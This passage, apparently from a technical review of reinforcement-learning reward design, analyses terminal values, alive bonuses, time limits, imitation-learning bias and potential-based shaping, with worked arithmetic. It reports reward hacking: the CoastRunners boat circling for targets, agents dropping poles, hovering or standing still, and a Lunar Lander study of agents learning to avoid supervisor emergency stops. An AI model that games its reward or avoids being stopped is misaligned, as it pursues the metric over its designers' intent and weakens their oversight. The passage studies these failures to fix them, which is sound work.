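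The researchers then trained new agents on each person's final weights. With the extra score, the agents put at least one leg on the pad in 63% of test flights, compared with 20% without it. Agents trained on the default reward succeeded every time. The 20% is an average over five people with a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's weights must have worked almost perfectly and the other four people's hardly ever.

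The participants revised their weights more than 40 times on average, so carelessness does not explain the failures. Muslimani and colleagues chose Lunar Lander partly because its default weights range from 0.03 for a side engine to 100 for a crash, which makes them hard to guess. But the participants could change everything at once, so the results cannot show how many failures came from a badly chosen crash penalty, or whether the failed agents hovered.

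### A version built for hovering

In *SALSA-RL*, Li and Maulik (2026) changed the reward function to make hovering the intended task. They wanted a hovering agent on which to test a method of analysing how steadily an agent controls a machine. The last two rows of the table assume a steady hover with the engine at 57% power.

| | Standard reward | Li and Maulik's version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing or leaving the screen | −100 | −300 |
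| Touching the ground with a leg | +10 | −300 |
| Coming to rest | +100 | no bonus |
| Alive bonus per step | none | +0.2 |
| Main engine at full power, per step | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Position with the best shaping score | on the pad | a tenth of the screen's height above the pad |
| Hovering for ever, γ = 0.99 | −17 | +3 |
| Hovering for 1,000 steps, no discounting | −172 | +28 |

The alive bonus is only slightly larger than the cost of fuel, so the agent earns almost nothing by hovering. It hovers because every other outcome is much worse. According to Li and Maulik, the changes stop the agent from settling too early on landing or crashing, and the larger penalty discourages failure.

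Most of these changes are unnecessary for making hovering the best policy. With Li and Maulik's discount factor of 0.99, changing the reward for coming to rest from +100 to −100 would be enough, because hovering forever would lose 17 points, while any contact with the ground would lead to a 100-point penalty. Adding only the alive bonus would not be enough, because hovering would be worth 3 points and a landing 100 steps away would still be worth 37.

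Without discounting, the alive bonus matters more. If there were no bonus and both landing and crashing scored −100, crashing early would be better than hovering for a full episode, which would lose 172 points to fuel. With a penalty of 300, hovering would be better even without the bonus.

Li and Maulik show four flights from different starting conditions. In three, the agent's control of the craft became steadier over time, but in the other the craft crashed, despite the penalty of 300. Their analysis showed the agent's control becoming unstable several steps before the craft's movement showed signs of the crash. The reward function strongly favoured staying in the air, so a larger penalty would have done little to help an agent that had not learned how to recover.

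## Walking robots and pendulums: when zero is a reward

Lunar Lander's designers chose a penalty for crashing. Ending an episode can also act as a bonus or a penalty when the designer has attached no reward to it, because learning algorithms treat everything after a terminal state as worth zero.

With γ = 0.99, an agent that expects −1 at every step forever values its future at −100, so ending the episode at the next step raises that value by 99. If the agent expects +1 at every step, the same ending lowers the value by 99. Ending an Atari episode when a life is lost has the same kind of effect. Researchers have trained agents on the same simulated robot with positive rewards and with negative ones, and the results show both effects clearly.

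### One pendulum, two reward scales

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) used two simple tasks. In the double pendulum, a cart has to balance two poles, one hinged on top of the other, and the episode ends if they fall. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. Each task had a version for each of two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet.

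Kobayashi shifted the rewards so that they were always positive or always negative. The pendulum task normally gives a reward of up to 10 per step, so he kept those rewards for the positive version and subtracted 10 for the negative one. Reacher's rewards are normally negative in MuJoCo and can be either in PyBullet, so he added or subtracted 10 as needed.

He trained agents with two algorithms, one based on PPO and one on SAC, both standard methods for robot control. He compared three ways of handling the end of an episode. "Zero" is the usual practice. "Ignore" keeps the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had continued. "Underest" is his own remedy. Each combination ran for 2,000 episodes with 12 random seeds. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better.

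| Task and sign of rewards | PPO-based, zero | PPO-based, ignore | PPO-based, underest | SAC-based, zero | SAC-based, ignore | SAC-based, underest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (MuJoCo), positive | 5,501 | 1,031 | 8,003 | 8,662 | 9,357 | 9,358 |
| Pendulum (MuJoCo), negative | 35.6 | 61.2 | 6,020 | 35.5 | 6,443 | 8,132 |
| Pendulum (PyBullet), positive | 8,341 | 1,916 | 5,976 | 7,458 | 6,666 | 9,043 |
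| Pendulum (PyBullet), negative | 140.5 | 1,117 | 6,630 | 139.7 | 6,256 | 9,125 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo), positive | −12.0 | −7.2 | −10.3 | −15.2 | −6.1 | −7.2 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo), negative | −8.6 | −7.3 | −11.4 | −6.3 | −7.3 | −8.0 |
| Reacher (PyBullet), positive | 16.6 | 18.7 | 18.6 | −5.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Reacher (PyBullet), negative | 1.5 | 15.3 | 16.8 | −11.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

With the SAC-based algorithm and the usual zero at termination, the mean return on the MuJoCo pendulum falls from 8,662 to 35.5 when the rewards are made negative. The standard deviation across the 12 runs is 0.0, so they all learned practically the same behaviour.

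The scores are evidently on the original scale, since a return of 35.5 would be impossible if every reward were negative, so they show roughly what the agents did. A step earns at most 10, so a score of 35.5 takes at least four steps, and the poles probably fell after about that many. A skilled agent scores about 9,357 over 1,000 steps, or 9.36 per step. Subtracting 10 leaves −0.64 per step, for a discounted return of about −64 with γ = 0.99, compared with about −4.5 for dropping the poles after four steps.

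Under the shifted rewards, dropping the poles is the best policy. The algorithms found that policy, so more training would not have helped. In the wolf and hovering lander examples, by contrast, the rewards favoured the intended task once the agent had enough skill.

Kobayashi instead attributes the problem to the zero, and writes that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, citing Ng and colleagues' reward-shaping theorem. That is true when all episodes have the same length, but not when the agent can shorten them, as the corridor with the pit showed. To keep the original ranking of policies with γ = 0.99, the step on which the poles fall would need an offset of −1,000 instead of −10.

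*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect with two small test tasks set in a three-state world. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going. EarlyTerm− is identical except that every reward is 2 lower, at −1, so the agent should end the episode at once.

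### Why the reaching task behaves differently

Reacher, a MuJoCo task, shows the reverse of the pendulum's pattern. With the usual terminal value of zero, both algorithms did worse when rewards were positive. Kobayashi suggests that ending the episode looked bad to the agent, so it kept exploring after reaching the target.

That explanation is doubtful, because only the 50-step time limit ends an episode in this task. The agent can't avoid the ending or bring it forward, so the offset doesn't change which policy is best. A more likely cause is noise in the learning targets. The agent does not observe the time, so one step in 50 seems to end the episode at random. With rewards of about 10 and γ = 0.99, its value estimate settles near

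10 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) = 336.

The target is then 10 on the last step and about 342 on any other, whatever the arm is doing. With the original rewards of roughly −0.13 per step, the difference is only about 4 points. The better choice of movement may be worth a fraction of a point, which is much harder to detect against a difference of 332 than against one of 4. The "ignore" results fit this account, since removing the special treatment of the last step raised the SAC-based score with positive rewards from −15.2 to −6.1.

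The PyBullet version is an exception to the reverse pattern, because both algorithms did worse there with negative rewards. Kobayashi attributes this to a local optimum. The PPO-based score of 1.5 has a standard deviation of 17.3, so some runs learned the task and others failed badly.

### Setting the value after an ending below the estimate

Kobayashi's remedy replaces the zero with a deliberately low guess. At a terminal state, the program keeps the discounted estimate for the next state and then subtracts a correction that is never negative:

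target = r + γV(next) − correction

The correction grows with the gap between the estimates for the current and next states, and with the gap between the current estimate and r / (1 − γ), the value of receiving the latest reward for ever. Both gaps are small when the machine has settled into a steady state, as it may have when time runs out, and larger after a sudden failure. With Kobayashi's settings and γ = 0.99, the correction is roughly an eighth of the sum of the two gaps.

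Suppose an agent with negative rewards drops the poles and receives −1 on that step, and that it values both the current and the next state at −60. The three methods then use these targets:

- zero: −1
- ignore: −1 + (0.99 × −60) = −60.4
- underest: −60.4 − 4.9 = −65.3

When ending the episode has the usual value of zero, dropping the poles looks far better to the agent than anything else it has tried. Kobayashi's rule makes dropping them look slightly worse than continuing to balance them.

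This fixed the failure on the negative pendulum in every case, raising the SAC-based result in MuJoCo from 35.5 to 8,132. But the method was not always the best of the three. The PPO-based agent did better with the usual zero on the positive PyBullet pendulum, and some of the method's averages include failed runs. For example, the 6,020 in the table has a standard deviation of 4,172. For the SAC-based algorithm, much of the improvement came from not using zero, since "ignore" also reached 6,443.

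A test on a real robot distinguished between the two alternatives. The robot was a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, and it had to swing as far as possible with all the joints moving together. Its rewards were all negative and did not depend on current, but an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. Kobayashi ran three trials with each method.

With the usual zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. With "ignore", it kept overloading them because its targets did not distinguish an overload from an ordinary step. Only the robot trained with the deliberately low value learned to swing while keeping its current down. There were only three trials, but the result with zero is expected from the arithmetic in any task with negative rewards and an easy way to fail.

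Assigning a low value after every ending changes the task as well as how the agent learns. It helps when endings are failures, but it also makes success look worse, which could discourage an agent from finishing. Kobayashi considers this less dangerous, because an agent that keeps looking for something better after a success does less harm than one that repeats a failure. A designer who knows which endings are failures can get the same protection by penalizing those endings heavily enough.

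### Why designers end episodes at a fall

Designers could avoid the problem by never ending an episode early, but early endings make walking much easier to learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of a robot that walks well for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes for the rest of the episode, collecting penalties for wasted energy. Those penalties can hide the ten good seconds. If the episode ends at the fall, the algorithm can still reinforce the earlier walking.

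Ending episodes early also closes off some loopholes. One experiment removed the rule that ended a simulated walker's episode when its body dropped too low. The walker fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows how ending an episode can remove one bad solution and create another. One example is a single pendulum whose policy has one adjustable number, θ. The motor's torque is θ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so a negative θ pushes the pendulum back towards upright and a positive θ pushes it further over. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque.

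Hämäläinen and colleagues could plot the total cost of every policy because each is defined by a single number, θ. The cost is lowest when θ is about −0.1, but there is a second low point near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs straight down. They compare this effort-saving policy to a simulated person who lies on the ground because moving takes too much effort.

They then ended each episode when the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). The pendulum could no longer hang down, but a new local optimum appeared at θ = 0.5, where the motor throws the pendulum over the limit as fast as it can so that the penalties stop. Because this optimum is only local, an algorithm that starts close to the right answer will still find it, but one that starts on the wrong side may never do so. In Kobayashi's negative pendulum, by contrast, falling was the best policy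 overall.

Either a penalty for ending the episode or an alive bonus removes the new low point. Hämäläinen and colleagues also suggest turning each cost into a reward between 0 and 1, so that a further step can never lower the total. The designer then has no penalty or bonus to tune, but the converted rewards slowed learning in some of their tests.

### The alive bonus

The standard walking tasks use the alive bonus. In Hopper, the agent controls a one-legged figure. In Walker2d, it controls a flat figure with a torso and two legs that has to walk to the right, according to the Farama Foundation. Gym's documentation gives Walker2d's reward as an alive bonus plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared motor commands. An episode ends early if the figure falls.

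The bonus discourages falling, but it also rewards the agent for standing still. A robot that walks reliably always earns more than one that stands, since it gets the same bonus plus the reward for speed. But while the robot is still learning and falls often, standing still can earn more than trying to walk.

Suppose walking earns an extra 1 per step and γ = 0.99. If the agent has the same chance of falling at every step, walking earns more than standing only if the agent walks for an average of more than 99 steps per point of alive bonus before falling. The table compares this calculation with an experiment in which Reda, Tao and van de Panne (*Learning to Locomote*, 2020) trained agents on PyBullet's version of Walker2D with three different alive bonuses.

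| Alive bonus per step | Steps a walker must average before falling to beat standing | What Reda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | the agent falls forward |
| 1 (the default) | 99 | by far the best score |
| 5 | 495 | the agent balances but never steps forward |

Reda and colleagues ran each setting ten times and left the bonus out of the test scores to compare the agents fairly. With no bonus, the agent could collect some reward for speed by falling forward, and it rarely stayed up long enough to discover walking. With a bonus of 5, the agent would lose too much reward by falling to risk trying to walk. Reda and colleagues treat both results as local optima, and the calculation supports this, because a skilled walker would earn the most under all three bonuses.

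Reda and colleagues also found that the way an agent controls its joints affects how easily it falls into this trap. In many robots, the policy chooses target angles and a simpler controller works out the forces. Such an agent can stand still by always choosing the same angles, which is easy to learn. To get it walking, they first trained it from a wider variety of starting poses.

The bonus is largest in Humanoid, where a three-dimensional figure earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that standing still for 1,000 time steps earns almost 5,000 points. Some earlier researchers had counted the task as learned at a score of 2,500, about half of what an agent could earn by standing still.

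The paper's own algorithm changes a policy's settings at random and keeps the changes that score well. With the default rewards, it found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. The designers probably meant the bonus for agents that choose their actions partly at random, which cannot stand perfectly still. The researchers therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it for the tests. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022), which used another search method, reports the same behavior in Humanoid and the same solution.

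Removing the bonus worked for these methods, but Reda and colleagues' agent fell forward without it. The right bonus therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the robot, much as the safest path past the cliff depended on whether the agent used Q-learning or Sarsa.

### BipedalWalker's penalty for a fall

BipedalWalker discourages falling with a terminal penalty instead of an alive bonus. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page, a two-legged robot earns a little over 300 points for walking to the far end of the course, loses 100 if it falls, and pays a small amount for using its motors. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) gives the reward for an ordinary step:

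130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in the body's angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied)

When the robot falls, a reward of −100 replaces this amount. Standing still earns about 0, while a robot that covers part of the course and then falls keeps its points for distance and loses 100. Without discounting, it must cover a third of the course before falling to do better than standing still. With γ = 0.99 and a pace that would finish the course in 1,000 steps, it needs about 146 steps, because discounting shrinks the later penalty more than the earlier rewards for progress. An untrained robot may fall long before that, in which case it would earn more by standing still.

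Some researchers have reduced the penalty. *Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient Method for Bipedal Locomotion on Rough Terrain Challenge* (2017) rewards only speed and uses a "mild" penalty of 20 for a fall. With the standard reward for distance, this penalty would lower the requirement from 146 steps to about 51.

Dibachi and Azoulay (2021), in *Teaching a Robot to Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, kept the standard task and used a policy that stays still as one baseline. Their deep Q-learning agent often settled early on poor behaviour, while a random search method like the one that had stood still in Humanoid solved the task. They suspect deep Q-learning failed because they had reduced the robot's continuous range of movements to a few coarse choices. That would be a failure of learning rather than of the reward, but they did not test other penalties, so the 100-point penalty may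 also have contributed.

The penalty is still in use. *TRACED* (2025), for example, trains agents on a harder version of the course with stairs, gaps and stumps, where a fall earns a reward of −100.

### Time limits that look like failures

As in the CartPole example, a program that wrongly treats a time limit as a terminal state makes running out of time look as bad as falling over.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) found that this error can get worse as the agent improves. A beginner at Walker2d usually falls before the time limit, but a better agent often reaches it, and then sees the same healthy posture followed sometimes by a high value and sometimes by zero. In several tasks, standard PPO agents at first kept up with agents that could observe the remaining time, then stopped improving. The difference was greater without discounting. One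 Hopper agent that could not see the time learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus.

Pardo and colleagues argue that an agent needs to observe the remaining time when the time limit is part of the task. In their example, a jump earns +1 but leads to a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which is impossible for an agent that cannot tell when that is. When they gave a Hopper agent the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to hop forward and then throw itself towards the finish just before the end, gaining a little extra distance.

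That final dive would be a fall if the episode continued. For a robot meant to hop indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues instead treated the time limit as a truncation. Agents trained this way on only 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The error also affects tasks with a penalty for each step, where it makes running out of time look better than it is. Using a grid where every step gives a reward of −1, Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents learned much more slowly when they kept a larger memory of past steps. The time limit had added false endings to that memory. Once the program stopped treating them as real, memory size made almost no difference.

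Reda and colleagues confirmed the benefit with a different algorithm, TD3. It was greatest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. Kobayashi's simulations also treated time limits as endings. This probably explains why, in a running task where the simulated cheetah cannot fail, his SAC-based agent scored 433 with the usual zero and 709 when it ignored the ending.

### Imitation learning that works without an expert

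The zero can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour instead of a designer's reward function. One popular method, GAIL, trains a classifier called the discriminator to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert. The more the agent's actions resemble the expert's, the more reward it receives.

Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that the choice affects how the agent treats endings:

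| Reward formula | Possible values | Reward when D = 0.5 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | +0.69 | towards long episodes |
| log D | always negative | −0.69 | towards short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 | towards short episodes early in training |

The formula in the last row, from a related method called AIRL, can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training, the discriminator easily detects the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode quickly.

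To measure the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues computed rewards with the first formula, using an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5. The agent therefore received 0.69 at every step, whatever it did, and had no demonstrations to learn from. It still scored about 1,000 points in Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The constant reward worked as an alive bonus, but a researcher who saw only the score might have attributed it to imitation.

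The same formula fails in a task that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Suppose that an agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, which are worth 0.69 and 1.10. The move back is worth about 0, since the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

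- direct route: 0.69 + (0.99 × 1.10) = 1.78
- route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + (0.98 × 0.69) + (0.97 × 1.10) = 2.44

With this formula, the agent gets more reward for imitating the expert badly. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach for or push blocks, agents using the formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues add the state after the end of an episode to both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The discriminator then scores that state too, and the program learns a reward for it instead of assuming zero. Finishing the task earns reward if the expert always finishes, and falling earns none if the expert never falls. With this change, the robot arm learned from the same kind of human demonstrations.

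The EarlyTerm tasks later exposed the bias in existing software. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+, where the agent should keep going, but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Although all three were supposed to implement the same algorithm, a comparison on walking tasks alone would have favoured the two that happened to reward long episodes.

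### Stopping a robot from outside

Robot designers also end episodes early to discourage dangerous or wasteful movements. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of robot training tasks, ends an episode when a legged robot uses too much power. For handstands, its designers lowered the limit in stages from 400 to 200 watts as the robot improved. The rule resembles the current limit on Kobayashi's hanging robot. It discourages high power only if the robot expects positive reward from continuing. If the rewards were negative, the robot would learn to exceed the limit in order to end the episode.

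When a supervisor presses an emergency stop, the designer must decide whether to treat the stop as a termination or a truncation. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that start with a reasonably good policy and improve it by learning from such stops. Each stop normally gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0, while a separate term keeps the agent close to its original policy.

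In one test on Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for a stop to 0 as well. With no explicit penalty for being stopped, the agent should have kept its original policy. But the program marked each stop as terminal, and the agent still learned to avoid stops, while its success rate collapsed. They explain that the agent lost all the reward it could have collected after a stop, and that this loss outweighed the term meant to keep it close to its original policy.

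They solved the problem by treating a stop as a truncation. The target for a stop changes from −e to −e + γV(next), where e is 1 when the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise. The stop then carries only the penalty that the designer chose.

An agent that only avoids stops may also fail at its task. In another Lunar Lander test, the supervisor stopped the craft if it came down too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which learns from the stops but ignores the original policy, taught the agent to stay away from the ground, much like the hovering agents in the student reports. Pronovost and colleagues' method, which also uses the original policy, taught it to land. When stops came 64 steps late, their method succeeded in 99% of flights and the earlier one in 2%. The supervisor was itself a program, so these experiments do not show how well either method would work with a human supervisor,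 whose decisions are less regular.

A finished policy's evaluation score can have the same bias as the reward. A robot that falls in its first second has had little time to stray from its commanded path, so adding up its error only until the fall would make it look accurate. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which uses a program to search for good reward functions for the walking robots ANYmal and Cassie, adds a penalty for falls to each policy's tracking error before comparing the candidates.

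## The CoastRunners boat and rewards for partial progress

An alive bonus can help a robot learn to walk, but it can also make standing still worthwhile. Rewards for partial progress carry a similar risk. If an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly, it may earn more by repeating one part of a task than by finishing it. The best-known example is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners.

### The boat in the lagoon

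OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets beside the route and get no points for moving along the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

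The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

The human players may have been trying to win the race, so beating their scores is weak evidence by itself that the reward was at fault. OpenAI also reports that circling scored more than a boat could get by completing the course normally, which is stronger evidence. If circling does score more, further training would only make the boat circle more efficiently.

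*AI Finds A Way* points out that the layout of the course matters as much as the scoring rule. With no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the same scoring rule might have produced a boat that raced. The paper also calls CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents.

### When finishing beats circling

A prize for finishing could have sent the boat back to the race, if it was large enough. OpenAI's post does not list the game's point values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that circling brings 3 points every 10 steps, or 0.3 per step on average. The race takes 100 steps, ends the episode and brings only a prize of F at the finish. The discounted returns are:

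- circle for ever: 0.3 / (1 − γ)
- finish the race: γ⁹⁹ × F

Racing is better when F > 0.3 / [(1 − γ) × γ⁹⁹].

| Discount factor | Return from circling | Weight of a prize at step 100 | Racing is better if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 0.006 | 963 |
| 0.98 | 15 | 0.135 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.370 | 81 |
| 0.995 | 60 | 0.609 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 300 | 0.906 | 331 |
| none, 1,000-step limit | 300 | 1 | 300 |

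The required prize is smallest in the middle of the table, because a low discount factor makes the distant finish count for little and a high one gives nearly full weight to hundreds of future circles. For a race of n steps, the minimum is at γ = 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 here. A prize of 100 makes racing the best policy only if γ is between about 0.982 and 0.995, so a designer who raised γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted would make circling in the lagoon the best policy again.

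Targets along the course would reduce the prize for finishing needed to make racing worth more than circling. If the boat also collected 0.2 points per step while racing, that prize would fall from 81 to 47 at γ = 0.99. A penalty of 0.3 per step would cancel the reward for circling, but a boat that could not yet finish would then lose points by trying. If crashing ended the episode, the boat might learn to crash, as the wolf did.

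The simplest change is to stop the targets from reappearing. The boat could then collect the 3 points in the lagoon only once, so any prize, however small, would give it a reason to move on.

### The boat race in a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of CoastRunners among its test environments. The track is a ring of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets +3 when it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. A separate package, *safe grid gym*, lets people run the task as a Gym environment.

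The environment also keeps a performance score that the agent never sees. It measures what the designers want, which is clockwise progress around the track. According to the source code in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the hidden score goes up with each clockwise move and down with every other move, including a push against a wall. Counting one point per move, the two scores for an episode are:

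| Behaviour for 100 steps | Visible return | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps | 50 | 100 |
| Back and forth on one arrow tile | 50 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise laps | −100 | −100 |
| Pushing against a wall | −100 | −100 |

The first two visible returns are equal because arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so the agent receives +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on under either policy. They remain equal with discounting because the rewards arrive in the same order. The CoastRunners reward favoured the wrong policy, whereas this one gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

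Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN) on the task. They ran each algorithm for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high visible reward but low performance, because they moved back and forth instead of completing laps. An agent that moved back and forth perfectly would score 50 on the visible reward scale and 0 on the hidden performance scale. The paper shows the results in graphs, without exact figures.

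Both algorithms settled on the wrong behaviour, and the tie does not explain why. A likely reason is that this behaviour is easier to learn. To go back and forth, an agent needs to choose well on only two tiles, which it visits constantly, while a lap requires the right choice on all eight.

The test is arguably unfair, because the agent cannot know that the designers want laps. Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms are not to blame, but argue that people will often give agents incomplete rewards in practice, and that an agent could still do better by using general heuristics or asking people for feedback. They also point out that an agent that keeps falling into lava loses reward and so has an incentive to improve, while an agent with a faulty reward function has no such incentive to fix it.

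### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of Sarsa to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent would almost never reach a goal that far away by chance, so they added a reward for moving towards it. But they did not penalize moving away, and the agent learned to ride in a loop.

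Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle 10 metres across, it gets 10 metres closer on one half of each lap and 10 metres further away on the other. Each lap is 31.4 metres long and earns 10 points. That is 1/π, or about 32%, of what the agent earns per metre by riding straight, but the circling bicycle never has to stop. After 3,142 metres it has also earned 1,000 points, and from then on it is ahead.

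The best policy again depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 per metre, riding straight is worth 100 points and circling about 32, so an agent that circled would do so only because it had not learned to steer well enough. Circling is better only when γ is above about 0.9996 per metre. An extra reward at the goal would raise that threshold.

Subtracting 1 point for each metre the agent moves away from the goal fixes the problem at any discount factor close to 1, because a lap then earns 10 points and loses 10. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem based on this idea in 1999.

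### The shaping theorem

The corridor example used this theorem without proving it. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), usually higher for states closer to the goal, and a move from s to s′ brings a shaping reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. The proof needs only some adding up. Suppose that the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is

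[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. The same thing happens on a path of any length. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an episode of N steps as

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

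The agent's choices cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it is the potential of the state where the agent started. If the potential of the last state is zero, the middle term disappears, and the return of every path from s₀ changes by exactly −Φ(s₀). When moves are unreliable, a policy can lead to many different paths, but its average return still changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. In a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the middle term vanishes because γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows.

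A loop shows the cancellation most clearly. Let A, B and C have potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and let γ = 0.99. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A receives:

- A to B: (0.99 × 10) − 0 = 9.9
- B to C: (0.99 × 20) − 10 = 9.8
- C to A: (0.99 × 0) − 20 = −20

With discounting, the total is 9.9 + (0.99 × 9.8) − (0.9801 × 20) = 0. If the designer rewarded only the increases, as with the bicycle, the agent would gain about 20 points per loop. Leaving out the discount factor, as Lunar Lander's program does, gives rewards of 10, 10 and −20. Their discounted total is about 0.3, so the agent still gains a little from each loop, because the positive rewards come before the negative one.

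Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the observation that, in the undiscounted case, shaping rewards must add up to zero around every cycle, or the agent may have a reason to repeat the cycle. The slides note that a general form of this condition, that the shaping reward comes from a potential, is both sufficient and necessary for keeping the best policy unchanged. It is necessary for a designer who wants this guarantee without knowing how the environment works, because any other shaping reward changes the best policy in some environment.

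In a particular task, other changes may also be harmless. For example, lowering the reward for an action that is already worse than the alternatives does not affect the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

Researchers have used the theorem to fix other kinds of added reward. Many agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which can distract them from the task just as the targets in the lagoon did. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for converting such bonuses into a potential-based form. In Cliff Walking and in a grid where the agent must unlock a door, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and it could also speed up training.

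### The potential at the end of an episode

The theorem's condition about endings is easy to overlook. Grześ illustrates it with an agent that must choose between two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 100, so the agent should take the second. Now suppose that the designer gives the first exit a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10 and the agent's current state a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are:

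- first exit: 0 + 1,000γ
- second exit: 100 + 10γ

The agent earns a higher discounted return at the wrong exit when the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the return is 990 at the wrong exit and 109.9 at the right one.

When an agent leaves a state, it loses the potential it gained by reaching that state. An agent never leaves a terminal state, so it keeps that state's potential as an accidental terminal reward. The designer may not notice, because this reward is not in the list of rewards for success and failure.

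It can also cancel a terminal penalty. Suppose that a designer sets Φ to 100 minus 10 points for each step between the agent and the goal. The agent starts five steps away, and there is a pit one step from the goal. Reaching the goal gives +10, falling into the pit gives −10, and the agent can also wait at the start until time runs out. Without discounting, and before subtracting the starting potential of 50 from every row, the values are:

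| Ending | Intended reward | Potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +10 | 100 | 110 |
| Pit | −10 | 90 | 80 |
| Time runs out at the start | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Under the intended rewards, an agent that will either reach the goal or fall into the pit should set out only if its chance of reaching the goal is above 50%. With the faulty shaping, it should always set out, because even falling into the pit scores 30 points more than waiting. The penalty for the pit is still in the program, but it no longer discourages attempts that are likely to fail.

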